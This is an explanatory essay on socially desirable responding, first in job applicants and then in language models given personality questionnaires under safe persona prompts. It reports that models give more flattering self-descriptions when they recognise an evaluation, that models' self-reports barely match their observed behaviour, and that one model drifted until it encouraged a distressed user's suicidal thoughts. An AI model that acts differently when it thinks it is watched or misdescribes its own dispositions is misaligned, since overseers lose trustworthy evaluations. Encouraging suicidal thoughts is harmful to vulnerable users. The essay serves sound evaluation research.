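# Faking Good on Questionnaires and Prompting AI Models into Safe Personas

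## What faking good is and what a persona prompt does

Faking good means answering a questionnaire in a way that makes you look better than your honest answers would. Psychologists know it best from hiring, where applicants have an obvious reason to flatter themselves on personality questionnaires. Researchers now give the same kind of questionnaire to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a similar doubt arises. If a developer instructs a model to be honest and careful, the model may describe itself that way whether or not it acts that way.

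### A personality questionnaire and its score

Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five, the broad traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Many researchers measure neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, and call intellect openness. Colby College's page *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* uses the names "negative emotionality" and "open-mindedness". HEXACO, a rival scheme, adds honesty-humility, the trait closest to what AI developers want from a safe model. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample item for this trait: "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large."

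The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public-domain collection of such statements. Its 50-item Big Five form uses a rating format, in which respondents rate each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Three of the ten conscientiousness statements are "Am always prepared", "Leave my belongings around" and "Get chores done right away". The instructions ask people to describe themselves as they are now, not as they wish to be, and promise confidentiality so that they can be honest. An employer can hardly promise confidentiality, since the answers go to whoever makes the hiring decision.

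Under IPIP's rules, the scorer adds up the ratings, leaving a rating as it is when the statement describes the trait and reversing it when the statement describes its opposite, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. Someone who rates those three statements 4, 2 and 3 therefore gets 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 out of a possible 15. The same person could instead answer 5, 1 and 5 and score 15.

### Faking good and self-deception

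The journalist Barbara Ehrenreich, who took low-wage jobs to write *Nickel and Dimed*, had to fill in tests of this sort. She took a hard line on drug use and theft but was a little less strict on other questions, to avoid looking as if she was faking. She came to think this was a mistake because an applicant "can never be too much of a suck-up", as she writes in a passage that opens Innovations Report's *I/O psychology*.

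Ehrenreich knew what she was doing, but a person can also give a flattering answer and believe it. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) calls this self-deception, an unconscious error in which people see themselves as more desirable than they are, and distinguishes it from faking, which is intentional. The term "socially desirable responding" covers both.

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus built a questionnaire that measures self-deception separately from deliberate faking, which he called impression management. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* page gives a sample item for each. "I am a completely rational person" measures self-deception, since people who agree with it may well believe it. "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" measures impression management, and the virtuous-looking answer is to deny it.

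The evidence for separating impression management from self-deception goes back to *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (Paulhus, 1984). Paulhus looked at which of the social desirability scales then in common use had scores that rose and fell together, and found two groups. He then compared answers people gave anonymously with answers they gave in public. Scores on the scales that belonged most clearly to impression management rose the most in public, as one would expect if people were trying to impress an audience. Paulhus recommended correcting personality questionnaires for impression management but not for self-deception. Later researchers have not always found such a clear division.

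Deliberate and unconscious distortion are hard to distinguish in a language model, but researchers can compare its answers under different conditions. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), models answer a Big Five questionnaire once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to fake good. The gap between the two scores measures how far a model's answers can move on request, which may be much further than they move unasked. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes a closer parallel to Paulhus's public condition, in which Salecha and colleagues found that models from several families gave more desirable Big Five answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them.

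### Four types of applicant faking

People can aim to impress in different ways, so intention alone does not sort applicants very well. Richard Griffith and colleagues distinguished four types in 2011, and Tett and Simonet use the same four. The example answers here all respond to the statement "Get chores done right away".

| Type | How the applicant arrives at the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
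| Fraudulent faking | Claims the opposite of what he believes about himself | He puts chores off for weeks, knows it, and marks 5 |
| Exaggeration | Starts from the truth and improves on it, knowingly or not | She is usually prompt, would honestly mark 4, and marks 5 |
| Reactive responding | Ignores himself and guesses what the employer wants | He supposes that a warehouse manager wants prompt workers and marks 5 |
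| Self-presentation | Describes the reputation she intends to have at work | She wants colleagues to see her as prompt, marks 5, and keeps up the part once hired |

All four applicants mark 5, so no one can tell them apart by their scores. The difference appears later, on the job, where the self-presenter keeps acting promptly and the reactive responder may stop. Tett and Simonet regard fraud, and to a lesser degree exaggeration, as what most people mean by faking. They place exaggeration that the applicant does not notice closer to self-deception. Psychologists disagree about whether any of this harms a test's predictions. Strict followers of socioanalytic theory, which holds that people are always managing how others see them, deny that faking exists because, in their view, there is no real self against which to check an answer.

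That objection has more force for a language model than for a person, but the types still apply if we look only at conduct. A model that describes itself as careful and then works carefully resembles the self-presenter. If it describes itself as careful on the questionnaire but doesn't work carefully afterward, reactive responding is the better comparison.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts, a stage called pre-training. To do this well, the model has to reproduce the ways many different people talk and behave, so the resulting "base model" can continue a politician's speech or a quarrel between colleagues in character. Then, in post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters to make helpful and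 accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) interpret this second stage, post-training, as selecting and refining one character, "the Assistant", from the many the model can already simulate. They are unsure how complete this account is. They discuss one view in which the model is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the character, and an opposite view in which the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

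Developers can give a finished model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends using it to give the model a role, with the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." Older Anthropic documentation calls this "role prompting", and Yost and colleagues use the term "persona conditioning". A persona prompt is any prompt that tells a model what character to have or play. One for a safe persona might read: "You are honest and cautious. You admit what you do not know and respect the limits your user sets."

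A persona prompt adds text that the model's next prediction depends on, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and tried them on three open models of moderate size. When the role was close to the model's normal work, such as lawyer or researcher, the models typically took it on while still identifying themselves as AI. They also found that traits such as "transparent", "calm" and "conscientious" lie near the default Assistant in the models' internal activity. A safe persona has much the same traits, so the prompt describes a character that post-training has already largely installed. Good behaviour under the prompt therefore proves little unless someone has also tested the same model without it.

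### Dispositions without an inner self

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a usable definition for deciding whether a prompt has given a model a character. It defines a persona as the set of characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. The speaker may be formal at work and casual with friends but keeps the same values, and persona and situation together predict behaviour. The definition doesn't require feelings or a private self. Yost and colleagues similarly interpret a model's trait scores as stable tendencies across contexts and do not call them human personality.

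A disposition is what a model tends to do across a range of situations, including those where nobody asks it about itself. To measure dispositions, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 realistic dilemmas on which a user wants advice. Each dilemma has one action that shows a trait and one that goes against it. They drew 20 answers per dilemma from each model, and a second model sorted each answer by the action it recommended. If 14 of the 20 recommend the empathetic action, the model's rate for empathy in that situation is 70%. They told the models to commit to one course of action, which removes the hedging the models might otherwise do, and advice to a user is not the same as the model's own conduct when it has a task to carry out. The rate still measures behaviour, unlike a self-rating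 of 4 out of 5 for empathy.

### Three claims about a safe persona prompt

People who say that a persona prompt "makes a model safer" may have any of these claims in mind:

1. The prompt changes what the model says about itself.
2. The prompt changes what the model does while the prompt is present.
3. The prompt changes what the model does under pressure, over long tasks, or when it seems that nobody is watching.

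Each can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. A questionnaire gives direct evidence only of how the model describes itself. Behaviour in short, ordinary tasks can show that the prompt affects what the model does, but developers worry most about situations that are long and unusual.

Long tasks are worth testing separately, because even the character that comes from post-training can slip. The benchmark *ContextEcho* (2026) measures "persona drift", a gradual departure from the usual assistant character, in 23 models from 10 organisations during long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted almost at once, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly drifted. The drift was mostly in how models spoke and what they said they were, so it does not by itself show that they did anything unsafe. Lu and colleagues report a more serious case, in which Llama 3.3 70B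 talked with a simulated user in emotional distress and drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. In their experiments, though, coding requests kept models in character. Session length may explain why this differs from the *ContextEcho* results. Both studies concern the default assistant, and a persona set by a few sentences of prompt could hold better or worse.

### Correlation, effect size, reliability and validity

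Testing these claims requires four statistical ideas. The first is correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). For instance, IPIP's 20-item conscientiousness scale correlates at .74 with an older set of adjectives for the same trait. That is high, but both are self-reports, so people who flatter themselves on one will probably do so on the other.

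An effect size, *d*, expresses a difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores. Suppose a group averages 35 on a conscientiousness scale when answering honestly and 39 when trying to impress, with a standard deviation of 8. Then *d* = (39 − 35)/8 = 0.5. When the same respondents answer twice, researchers often divide by the spread of the individual changes instead. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* does this across the personas that each model plays:

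$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean change}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}$$

If nearly everyone in the example gains about four points, so that the changes have a standard deviation of only 2, then *d<sub>z</sub>* = 4/2 = 2. The average answer has moved as far as before, but the effect size is four times as large. Comparing a *d<sub>z</sub>* from models with a *d* from job applicants can therefore be badly misleading.

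Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or compares its items with one another. The usual figure for agreement among items is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation with each other, *r̄*:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

A long questionnaire can look very dependable even though any single item is a weak guide. The items of the 20-item conscientiousness scale correlate at only .27 on average, but the scale's alpha is (20 × .27)/(1 + 19 × .27) = .88. Ten such items would give .79. Shorter scales can still have high alphas. IPIP lists .80 for a ten-item orderliness scale and .85 for a ten-item assertiveness scale.

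Validity is how well a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Tett and Simonet insist that a correlation with job performance is not enough to make a score valid; the score must also reflect the trait the test is supposed to measure. Predictive validity is a narrower term for the correlation between a score and later or separate behaviour.

A measure can be highly reliable and have almost no predictive validity. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 self-report items about things language models in particular do, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave them 30 times to each of 25 models. Alpha was at least .93 on all five resulting scales. Contreras then had people rate samples of the same models' behaviour, and the average correlation between self-report and those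 ratings was .09. The two measures therefore shared less than 1% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40.

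## How far answers shift when looking good pays

If applicants barely change their answers, faking can hardly harm a questionnaire's predictions, so psychologists have worked hard to measure the change. Their estimates range from about a tenth of a standard deviation to almost a full one, depending mostly on whether they told volunteers to fake or studied real applicants. Some language models shift further than any of these human averages, though it is less clear why.

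### Volunteers told to fake

The simplest experiment gives people the same questionnaire twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best impression they can. Viswesvaran and Ones pooled many such experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. According to Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021) in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, when the same people answered both ways in that analysis, their scores rose by an average of .93 standard deviations for emotional stability, .89 for conscientiousness, .76 for openness, .54 for extraversion and .47 for agreeableness.

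Huber and colleagues also ran their own experiment with American workers recruited online. They asked some of the workers to pretend they were applying for a job and to answer as an ideal employee would. On a rating format covering 15 traits, these workers raised their scores by an average of .81 standard deviations. Ambition scores rose by a full standard deviation and humility scores by only .37, presumably because few people think employers are looking for humility. Honest and faked scores on the same scales correlated at just .32, so the faked answers revealed little about the person who gave them.

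Other participants had a reason to fake but no instruction to do so. The researchers told them to answer honestly, but added that people with the traits employers want would qualify for a second part of the study, which did not actually exist, and a chance at one of ten $10 bonuses. They also warned that false answers could lead to disqualification. These participants scored only .13 standard deviations higher on average than the honest group, and slightly lower on orderliness. A chance at $10 is a much weaker incentive than a job, and the researchers themselves thought it was weak. Still, the average shift on the same questionnaire was .81 or .13 standard deviations, depending on why people might want to fake.

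Telling people to fake a questionnaire removes most of the reasons a job applicant has to hold back. They don't risk a job or have to feel dishonest, and everyone who follows the instruction fakes at the same time. Such experiments therefore measure how much people can change their scores. They also show that people adjust their faking to whom they want to impress. In *People “fake-good” on personality self-reports more strongly in a job context*, 231 people first answered honestly and then tried to impress either an employer or a date. They improved their answers in both cases, but for many traits they improved them more for the employer.

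Part of this shift may come from a change of perspective rather than faking. Someone who thinks about herself at work may honestly describe a tidier and calmer person than the one her family knows. Röhner, Degro and colleagues (2025), in *A Registered Report to Disentangle the Effects of Frame of Reference*, set out to separate this effect from faking in experiments that imitate a hiring test.

*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023), a newer meta-analysis, compares rating formats with forced choice. It suggests that people can fake on both but generally gain less from it on forced choice, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026).

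### Applicants and non-applicants

Researchers can compare real applicants' scores with those of people who took the test with no job at stake. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, combined 33 such comparisons. Applicants scored .45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and .44 higher on emotional stability, about half the increase seen when people are told to fake. The differences in openness (.13) and extraversion (.11) were small. For some jobs, such as sales, the ranking of traits by size of difference changed substantially, which suggests that applicants improve the answers they think matter for that job.

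The weakness of this design is that the two groups contain different people. Current employees have already been through a hiring process, and some who disliked the work will have left. If the company hired them for their conscientiousness, their honest scores may be higher than the applicants' would be, and the comparison will underestimate faking. But employees may also take a research questionnaire less seriously than applicants take a hiring test, which Huber and colleagues list as a possible distortion of the gap.

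The average also doesn't show how many people faked. A gap of .45 could mean that every applicant added .45, or that half answered honestly and the other half added .90, about as much as people add when told to fake. If everyone added the same amount, the applicants would keep their order, but if only half faked, the honest half would fall behind people they might otherwise have beaten.

### The same applicants tested twice

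Testing real applicants a second time, when nothing depends on the result, avoids comparing different people. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, ask for more studies of this kind, with larger samples. These studies are hard to run because researchers have to persuade applicants to answer the same questions again for no reward.

Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, found 20 studies that tested the same people both as applicants and when the result didn't count. People described themselves moderately more favourably as applicants, and their scores were slightly less spread out. ITB Academic Tests gives the shifts as .59 for conscientiousness and .44 for extraversion, the latter four times the shift found by comparing separate groups.

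Studies that tested people first as applicants and later with nothing at stake found more faking than studies that used the reverse order. One likely reason is that people who have just answered honestly remember their answers and don't want to stray too far from them. Huber and colleagues used separate groups for their bonus experiment partly because they worried about this anchoring.

Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, invited people registering for the entrance exam to Austrian teacher training to fill in a short Big Five questionnaire, and told them it would not affect their result. The exam later included the same items. Testing in this order, with the low-stakes questionnaire first, tends to give smaller shifts. Among the 448 people whose answers the researchers could match, scores rose on all five traits, but by very different amounts.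 Emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, and conscientiousness from 4.30 to 4.44.

The authors report an effect size of .92 for emotional stability, but they divide by the spread of the individual changes, as in the *d<sub>z</sub>* formula. Dividing by the spread of the first set of scores, which is closer to what the other studies do, gives .49/.67 = .73. The last column of this table is calculated this way for all five traits.

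| Trait | Told to fake (Viswesvaran and Ones) | Applicants and non-applicants (Birkeland and colleagues) | Same applicants twice (Weissenbacher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .93 | .44 | .73 |
| Conscientiousness | .89 | .45 | .27 |
| Openness | .76 | .13 | .26 |
| Extraversion | .54 | .11 | .22 |
| Agreeableness | .47 | – | .19 |

The future teachers' small gain in conscientiousness doesn't necessarily mean they were honest about that trait. They had already rated themselves at 4.30 out of 5 when nothing was at stake, so their scores had little room to rise. They were also volunteers, about a quarter of those who sat the exam, and they knew they were about to apply. Some may have been presenting themselves well from the start.

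The researchers also looked at who fakes most. Men raised their emotional stability scores more than women did, and more intelligent applicants raised their emotional stability and conscientiousness scores more than less intelligent applicants did. But the predictors together explained at most 7% of the differences between people, so an employer could not use them to subtract the faking from an individual's score.

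### Models that recognise the questionnaire

Researchers can vary how obvious it is that they are assessing a language model's personality. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) did this with a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from IPIP in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. In one condition, they started a new conversation for each statement they asked the model to rate. In others, they put several statements in each prompt, up to 20 at a time. The statements and the rating scale stayed the same.

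GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave fairly neutral answers when asked one item at a time. With 20 items in each prompt, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its agreeableness from 3.64 to 4.41, while its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Openness and extraversion also rose. Salecha and colleagues divided these changes by the standard deviation of human scores, which makes them roughly comparable with the human figures. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population.

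They compared eight models using one item and ten items per prompt:

| Model | Developer | Average shift (human standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | .98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | .62 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | .48 |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | .37 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | .36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | .29 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | .18 |

Within each developer's range, the larger or newer model shifted more. People told to fake by researchers come close to GPT-4's average shift, and on conscientiousness, half of the models in the table shifted no more than ordinary applicants do. Co-author Johannes Eichstaedt therefore went too far when he said in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that "You never see this in humans." GPT-4 is unusual because it shifted so much without being asked to.

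Some evidence suggests that recognising the questionnaire causes the shift. After seeing five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its answers became more desirable even if it saw only one item. The effect was about as large as that of showing it five items together, so a longer prompt can't be the only cause. But recognition doesn't determine the size of the shift, since GPT-4 moved much further than Claude 3 even though both recognised the survey easily.

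A greater tendency to agree when statements come in a batch probably isn't the main cause of the shift. The standard questionnaire includes reversed statements, so a general tendency to agree should largely cancel out. If agreement were driving the shift, wording all the statements in the direction of the trait should have increased it, but GPT-4's shift stayed about the same, at 1.15 standard deviations compared with 1.22 on the standard version. When the researchers reversed every statement using negations, the shift fell to .54. They suggest that models may process negated statements somewhat differently, which would make the reversed version a less clean test.

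Rewording the items made little difference, so the models were probably not just reciting answers they had memorised with the original wording. Changing the order of the items or the amount of randomness in the models' output also made little difference.

### Health questionnaires and later models

All of those models are now old. O'Malley (2026) ran a later test with a similar design in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, giving four 2024 OpenAI models questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. O'Malley asked each model to imagine being a random member of the public and gave it the items either one at a time or all together, 100 times each way.

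In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the model gave healthier answers when shown the whole form. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score, for instance, dropped from 15.8 to 7.7 out of 21. Both exceptions were on the drinking questionnaire, where GPT-4o hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more alcohol use. Unlike in the earlier results, larger models did not consistently shift more, and the small GPT-4o mini shifted most on anxiety and depression.

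The effect sizes look enormous, up to *d* = 8.6 for that drop in anxiety, because O'Malley divides each change by the variation among a model's own answers, which are nearly the same each time. Dividing by the spread among people instead gives 2.4, which is still very large.

It is also doubtful that the models were trying to look good. When given single items, they described a member of the public with moderate to severe anxiety and depression, which is a strange description of an average person. All 14 of the healthier scores were also closer to the published average for the general population. The same pattern would have appeared if seeing the whole form had helped the models imagine an ordinary person better. O'Malley doesn't test the models against those averages, because the prompt left the imagined person's age and sex open. O'Malley does discuss other explanations, such as a longer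 prompt encouraging a more clinical style or single items drawing answers near the middle of the scale. Partly because of the earlier single-item experiment, O'Malley thinks it more likely that the models recognised an evaluation, but acknowledges that the study's design can't settle the matter.

The personality results are harder to explain as a shift toward more realistic answers. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, which uses a different Big Five questionnaire, lists human averages of 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism. GPT-4 already scored near those averages when it answered items one at a time, and it moved well past them when it answered in batches of 20. That gap is too wide for the difference between the questionnaires to matter much.

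The same paper gives scores for GPT-5, a newer model, averaged over 20 runs. It rated itself at 4.69 for conscientiousness and 4.27 for agreeableness, but only 3.10 for extraversion, slightly below the human average of 3.18. This looks more like a description of a good assistant than an attempt to claim every admired trait. The researchers didn't compare GPT-5's scores between conditions, so we can't tell whether it was exaggerating. Developers train their models to be reliable and cooperative, so some of the high self-rating may be accurate.

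### What the models might gain

In the human field studies, people know both times that they are filling in a personality questionnaire, and only the consequences change. Salecha and colleagues kept the consequences the same and varied whether the model could recognise the questionnaire. Their batches of 20 items therefore resemble the ordinary research setting in which psychologists collect *honest* answers. Human testing has no close equivalent of the single-item condition, and there is no particular reason to treat a model's answers there as its honest ones, since they may be what it produces when it has little to go on.

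To imitate a job application more closely, researchers could keep the whole questionnaire and tell the model that different things depend on its score. An instruction to fake good is easier to reproduce. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* tested nine models with that instruction and found consistently large shifts on rating formats, though the models were changing their answers on request.

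In the Stanford HAI interview, Eichstaedt suggests that models shift their answers without being told to because their training data includes people behaving this way, and because human feedback during post-training then rewarded similar behaviour. If he is right, training rewarded agreeable and composed answers in general, and the model gives them out of habit on a questionnaire where they gain it nothing, whereas a job applicant who answers the same way is usually trying to get hired.

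Models also lean toward socially desirable answers when they answer on behalf of other people. This counts against the idea that they are promoting themselves, because the answers aren't about them. O'Malley's models were playing a member of the public. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, GPT-4o stood in for survey respondents and likewise scored high on social desirability.

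Deliberate faking is still possible in some cases, but a change in average scores is weak evidence for it. The case is stronger for people because applicants adjust their answers to the job. A similar test for a model would be to tell it that the assessor wants a blunt critic who doesn't care about being liked. If the model still described itself as warm and agreeable, a trained habit would be the better explanation. If it described itself as blunter, it would be responding to what the assessor wanted, though it might be role-playing.

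In a test of a safe persona prompt, the number of items shown at once can matter as much as the prompt. If a researcher gives GPT-4 single items without the prompt and the full questionnaire with it, its conscientiousness score could rise by almost a point even if the persona has no effect. Using the full questionnaire both times solves that problem, but the prompt might then appear to do nothing because a model that already rates itself at 4.69 out of 5 without it can gain only .31.

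## Whether faking spoils a test: two positions and the evidence from hiring

Faking that raises scores all round need not hurt an employer, who mostly wants to know which applicants will do the job better than others. Psychologists disagree about whether faking makes that harder to tell. Tett and Simonet divide them into two camps, "faking is bad" and "faking is good", and argue for the first. They place people who think faking makes no difference close to the second camp, because neither group sees a reason to prevent faking.

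### Why faking might spoil a score

Tett and Simonet use the example of a company hiring wedding planners. The work takes careful attention to schedules, menus and budgets, so the company gives applicants a conscientiousness questionnaire and prefers high scorers. If everyone answers honestly, the scores rank applicants by how conscientious they believe they are. But applicants fake by different amounts, depending on things like ambition, intelligence and willingness to manipulate people. A high score may come from conscientiousness or from whatever makes people fake, and the company can't tell which.

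The least conscientious applicants can raise their scores the most by faking, so the biggest fakers are likely to be the people the company least wants.

A simplified calculation shows how faking can change a test's predictions. Suppose an applicant's score is an honest score plus some amount of faking, and that these two parts are unrelated and vary equally from person to person. If *r<sub>T</sub>* is the honest score's correlation with job performance and *r<sub>F</sub>* is faking's correlation with it, the whole score correlates with performance at

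$$r = \frac{r_T + r_F}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the honest score correlates at .20 with job performance and faking is unrelated to performance, the test's correlation falls to .14. If faking also correlates at .20 with performance, because people who fake well tend to work well, the test's correlation rises to .28. If everyone fakes by the same amount, the formula no longer applies and the correlation stays at .20. Real faking is more complicated. For example, faking unrelated to honest scores would spread applicants' scores out, but Hu and Connelly found them slightly less spread out, which fits the idea that people with low honest scores inflate their scores the most.

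Tett and Simonet object to faking even when it raises the correlation. In their view, a conscientiousness test that works because clever people fake it better is a poor intelligence test. A company that already tests intelligence would then be measuring it twice and conscientiousness hardly at all. A meta-analysis they cite, by Schilling and colleagues, gives some support to this worry. In it, cognitive ability correlated with personality scores at .11 to .26 in selection settings, compared with .00 to .16 elsewhere.

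### Why presenting well might be a skill

In a 2007 panel discussion that Tett and Simonet quote, one psychologist pointed out that Disney employees have to look cheerful every day, even while children stamp on their feet. He wondered how anyone who couldn't fake a personality item would manage the job. Another panellist worried more about applicants who don't fake, since they may not notice what a situation calls for.

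Robert Hogan's socioanalytic theory gives this intuition a fuller argument. Hogan and Blickle (2013), in *Socioanalytic Theory*, distinguish a person's identity, which is how she wants others to see her, from her reputation, which is how they actually see her. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. People don't answer a questionnaire by consulting an accurate record of their past. They reconstruct their memories to suit the story they tell about themselves, and they use the answers to tell others how they want to be regarded.
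2. They present themselves at work too, because they want acceptance and status there.
3. Social skill turns the identity someone wants into the reputation she gets. A person who presents herself well on a test will therefore tend to do so on the job.
4. Supervisors' ratings of performance largely reflect reputation, so presenting well on the test predicts good ratings.

On this view, an applicant deceives only when she presents herself in a way that people who know her would find out of character, and a test score means whatever it predicts.

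Hogan and Blickle support this with an experiment on 192 employees, whose supervisors rated their work. The researchers asked some employees to describe themselves as if applying for an attractive job, and the others to answer honestly with their family role in mind. The "applicants'" self-ratings correlated with two parts of their job performance, at .18 and .19, while the family group's self-ratings did not correlate with performance. Hogan and Blickle conclude that "just being yourself is the path to career disaster."

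That conclusion goes far beyond what this experiment supports. The two groups differed both in whether they were trying to impress and in which part of their lives they were describing. A group describing themselves honestly *at work* would have been a better comparison. The groups were also small, with about 96 people in each, so a gap between .19 and zero could easily arise by chance.

### Replies to the skill argument

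Tett and Simonet's most telling reply concerns the third and fourth steps. Someone who is good at managing impressions may do excellent work, but she may also be good at explaining away failures or working hard only when the boss is looking. Her supervisor would rate her highly either way. They cite Ingold and colleagues, who found that people who faked more on a personality test got higher performance ratings from their supervisors. They also cite Peterson and colleagues (2011), who found that people who faked more on a conscientiousness scale engaged in more counterproductive behaviour at work, such as calling in sick to play golf. These studies involved different people, so they don't prove that the same fakers impressed their bosses and misbehaved, but they show why a supervisor's rating is a weak test of whether good self-presentation leads to good conduct.

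The value of self-presentation probably also depends on the job. Tett and Simonet cite a study in which faking correlated with better sales performance, as one might expect, since faking on an application is a way of selling oneself. A later study of retail sales found no such link.

Tett and Simonet add that employers who want social skill and knowledge of the job could test for those directly. They also think the skill argument would undermine itself if people came to believe it. To gain from faking, an applicant has to realise that faking is the right strategy, decide to do it, and do it well. Once everyone knows that employers reward faking, nearly everyone with something to gain will do it, and applicants will differ only in how well they fake, which makes the personality questionnaire an indirect test of ability.

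An employer might reasonably answer that a test with the wrong label is still worth using if it picks better workers. Hogan and Blickle would agree, since they think tests are meant to predict what people do outside them. This argument depends largely on whether tests still predict performance when applicants have a reason to fake.

### The applicants who tried again

*Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection* (Hogan, Barrett and Hogan, 2007) uses personality questionnaire results from more than 266,000 applicants for a customer service job at a large American transport company. Six months after being rejected, 5,266 of them applied again and took the same questionnaire. The researchers reasoned that these people now had a strong incentive to improve their scores.

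Few scores changed. The researchers counted a score as changed only if it moved further than measurement error would explain, using a 95% threshold. Averaged over the Big Five, 3.6% of scores improved and 3.7% got worse. Measurement error alone should move about 5% of scores past that threshold, so it could account for most of the 7.3% that changed. For conscientiousness, 3.2% went up and 3.5% went down. Only three people changed on all five scales.

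However, the applicants wanted the job both times. Someone who marked 5 in January to get hired would probably mark 5 again in July for the same reason, so we should expect stable scores whether applicants fake a lot or not at all. Hogan and colleagues accept part of this, summarising their view as "all faking all the time" in a line that Tett and Simonet quote, but they conclude that faking doesn't matter. That follows only if people fake by similar amounts. An applicant who exaggerates equally on both occasions gets ahead of an honest competitor both times.

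Other researchers have found sizeable increases when applicants retake a personality test. Walmsley and Sackett suggest that the transport company may have given personality little weight, so rejected applicants worked on improving their other test results instead. The researchers who ran the transport company study also had a commercial interest. Robert and Joyce Hogan wrote the questionnaire it used, the Hogan Personality Inventory, and their company, Hogan Assessments, cites the study in *How Faking Impacts Personality Assessment Results* to tell customers that faking doesn't matter.

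A better test of whether applicants fake is to ask them for honest answers later. Griffith and colleagues did this in *Do applicants fake?* (2007). Between 30% and 50% of the people they retested had scored higher as applicants, depending on how large a difference they counted. Tett and Simonet report that the company would have made substantially different hiring decisions if it had used the later scores.

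### Predictive validity when a job is at stake

Hogan and Blickle also rely on a large meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), which found that people's scores on scales of socially desirable responding made no difference to how well personality tests predicted job performance. That is reassuring only if such scales can identify people who fake, since scales that couldn't would give the same result. Ones and colleagues also found that the scores did not predict performance ratings. This is a problem for the skill argument, because if the scales measure good self-presentation and that skill helps at work, high scorers should have received better ratings.

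More recent meta-analyses compare tests taken with and without a job at stake, so they don't need a scale to identify fakers. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, collected studies correlating conscientiousness with supervisors' ratings of overall performance. The average correlation was .18 for people already in the job and .14 for applicants, a difference that could be due to chance.

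This encouraging result for employers rests on only ten applicant samples, with about 2,500 people in total, compared with 92 samples of employees. The true average for applicants could plausibly be anywhere from .08 to .20. Some of the gap may also come from timing, because researchers have to wait to see how applicants perform but usually test and rate employees at the same time. Among employees whose performance was measured later, the correlation was .14, slightly below the .16 for applicants in studies with the same delay. Watrin and colleagues also suspect that some companies withhold disappointing results, which would make the published average too high.

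Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss of validity in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*. Across separate sets of studies, predictive validity was .17 when little was at stake and .13 when people were being tested for a job. In matched studies, which make the two settings easier to compare, it was .27 in low-stakes settings and .12 in high-stakes ones. Tett and Simonet had earlier pointed to a similar result from Jeong and colleagues (2017), who compared employees with hired applicants in four samples.

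| Comparison | Little at stake | Job at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, employees and applicants (Watrin and colleagues) | .18 | .14 |
| Unmatched studies (Loy and colleagues) | .17 | .13 |
| Matched studies (Loy and colleagues) | .27 | .12 |
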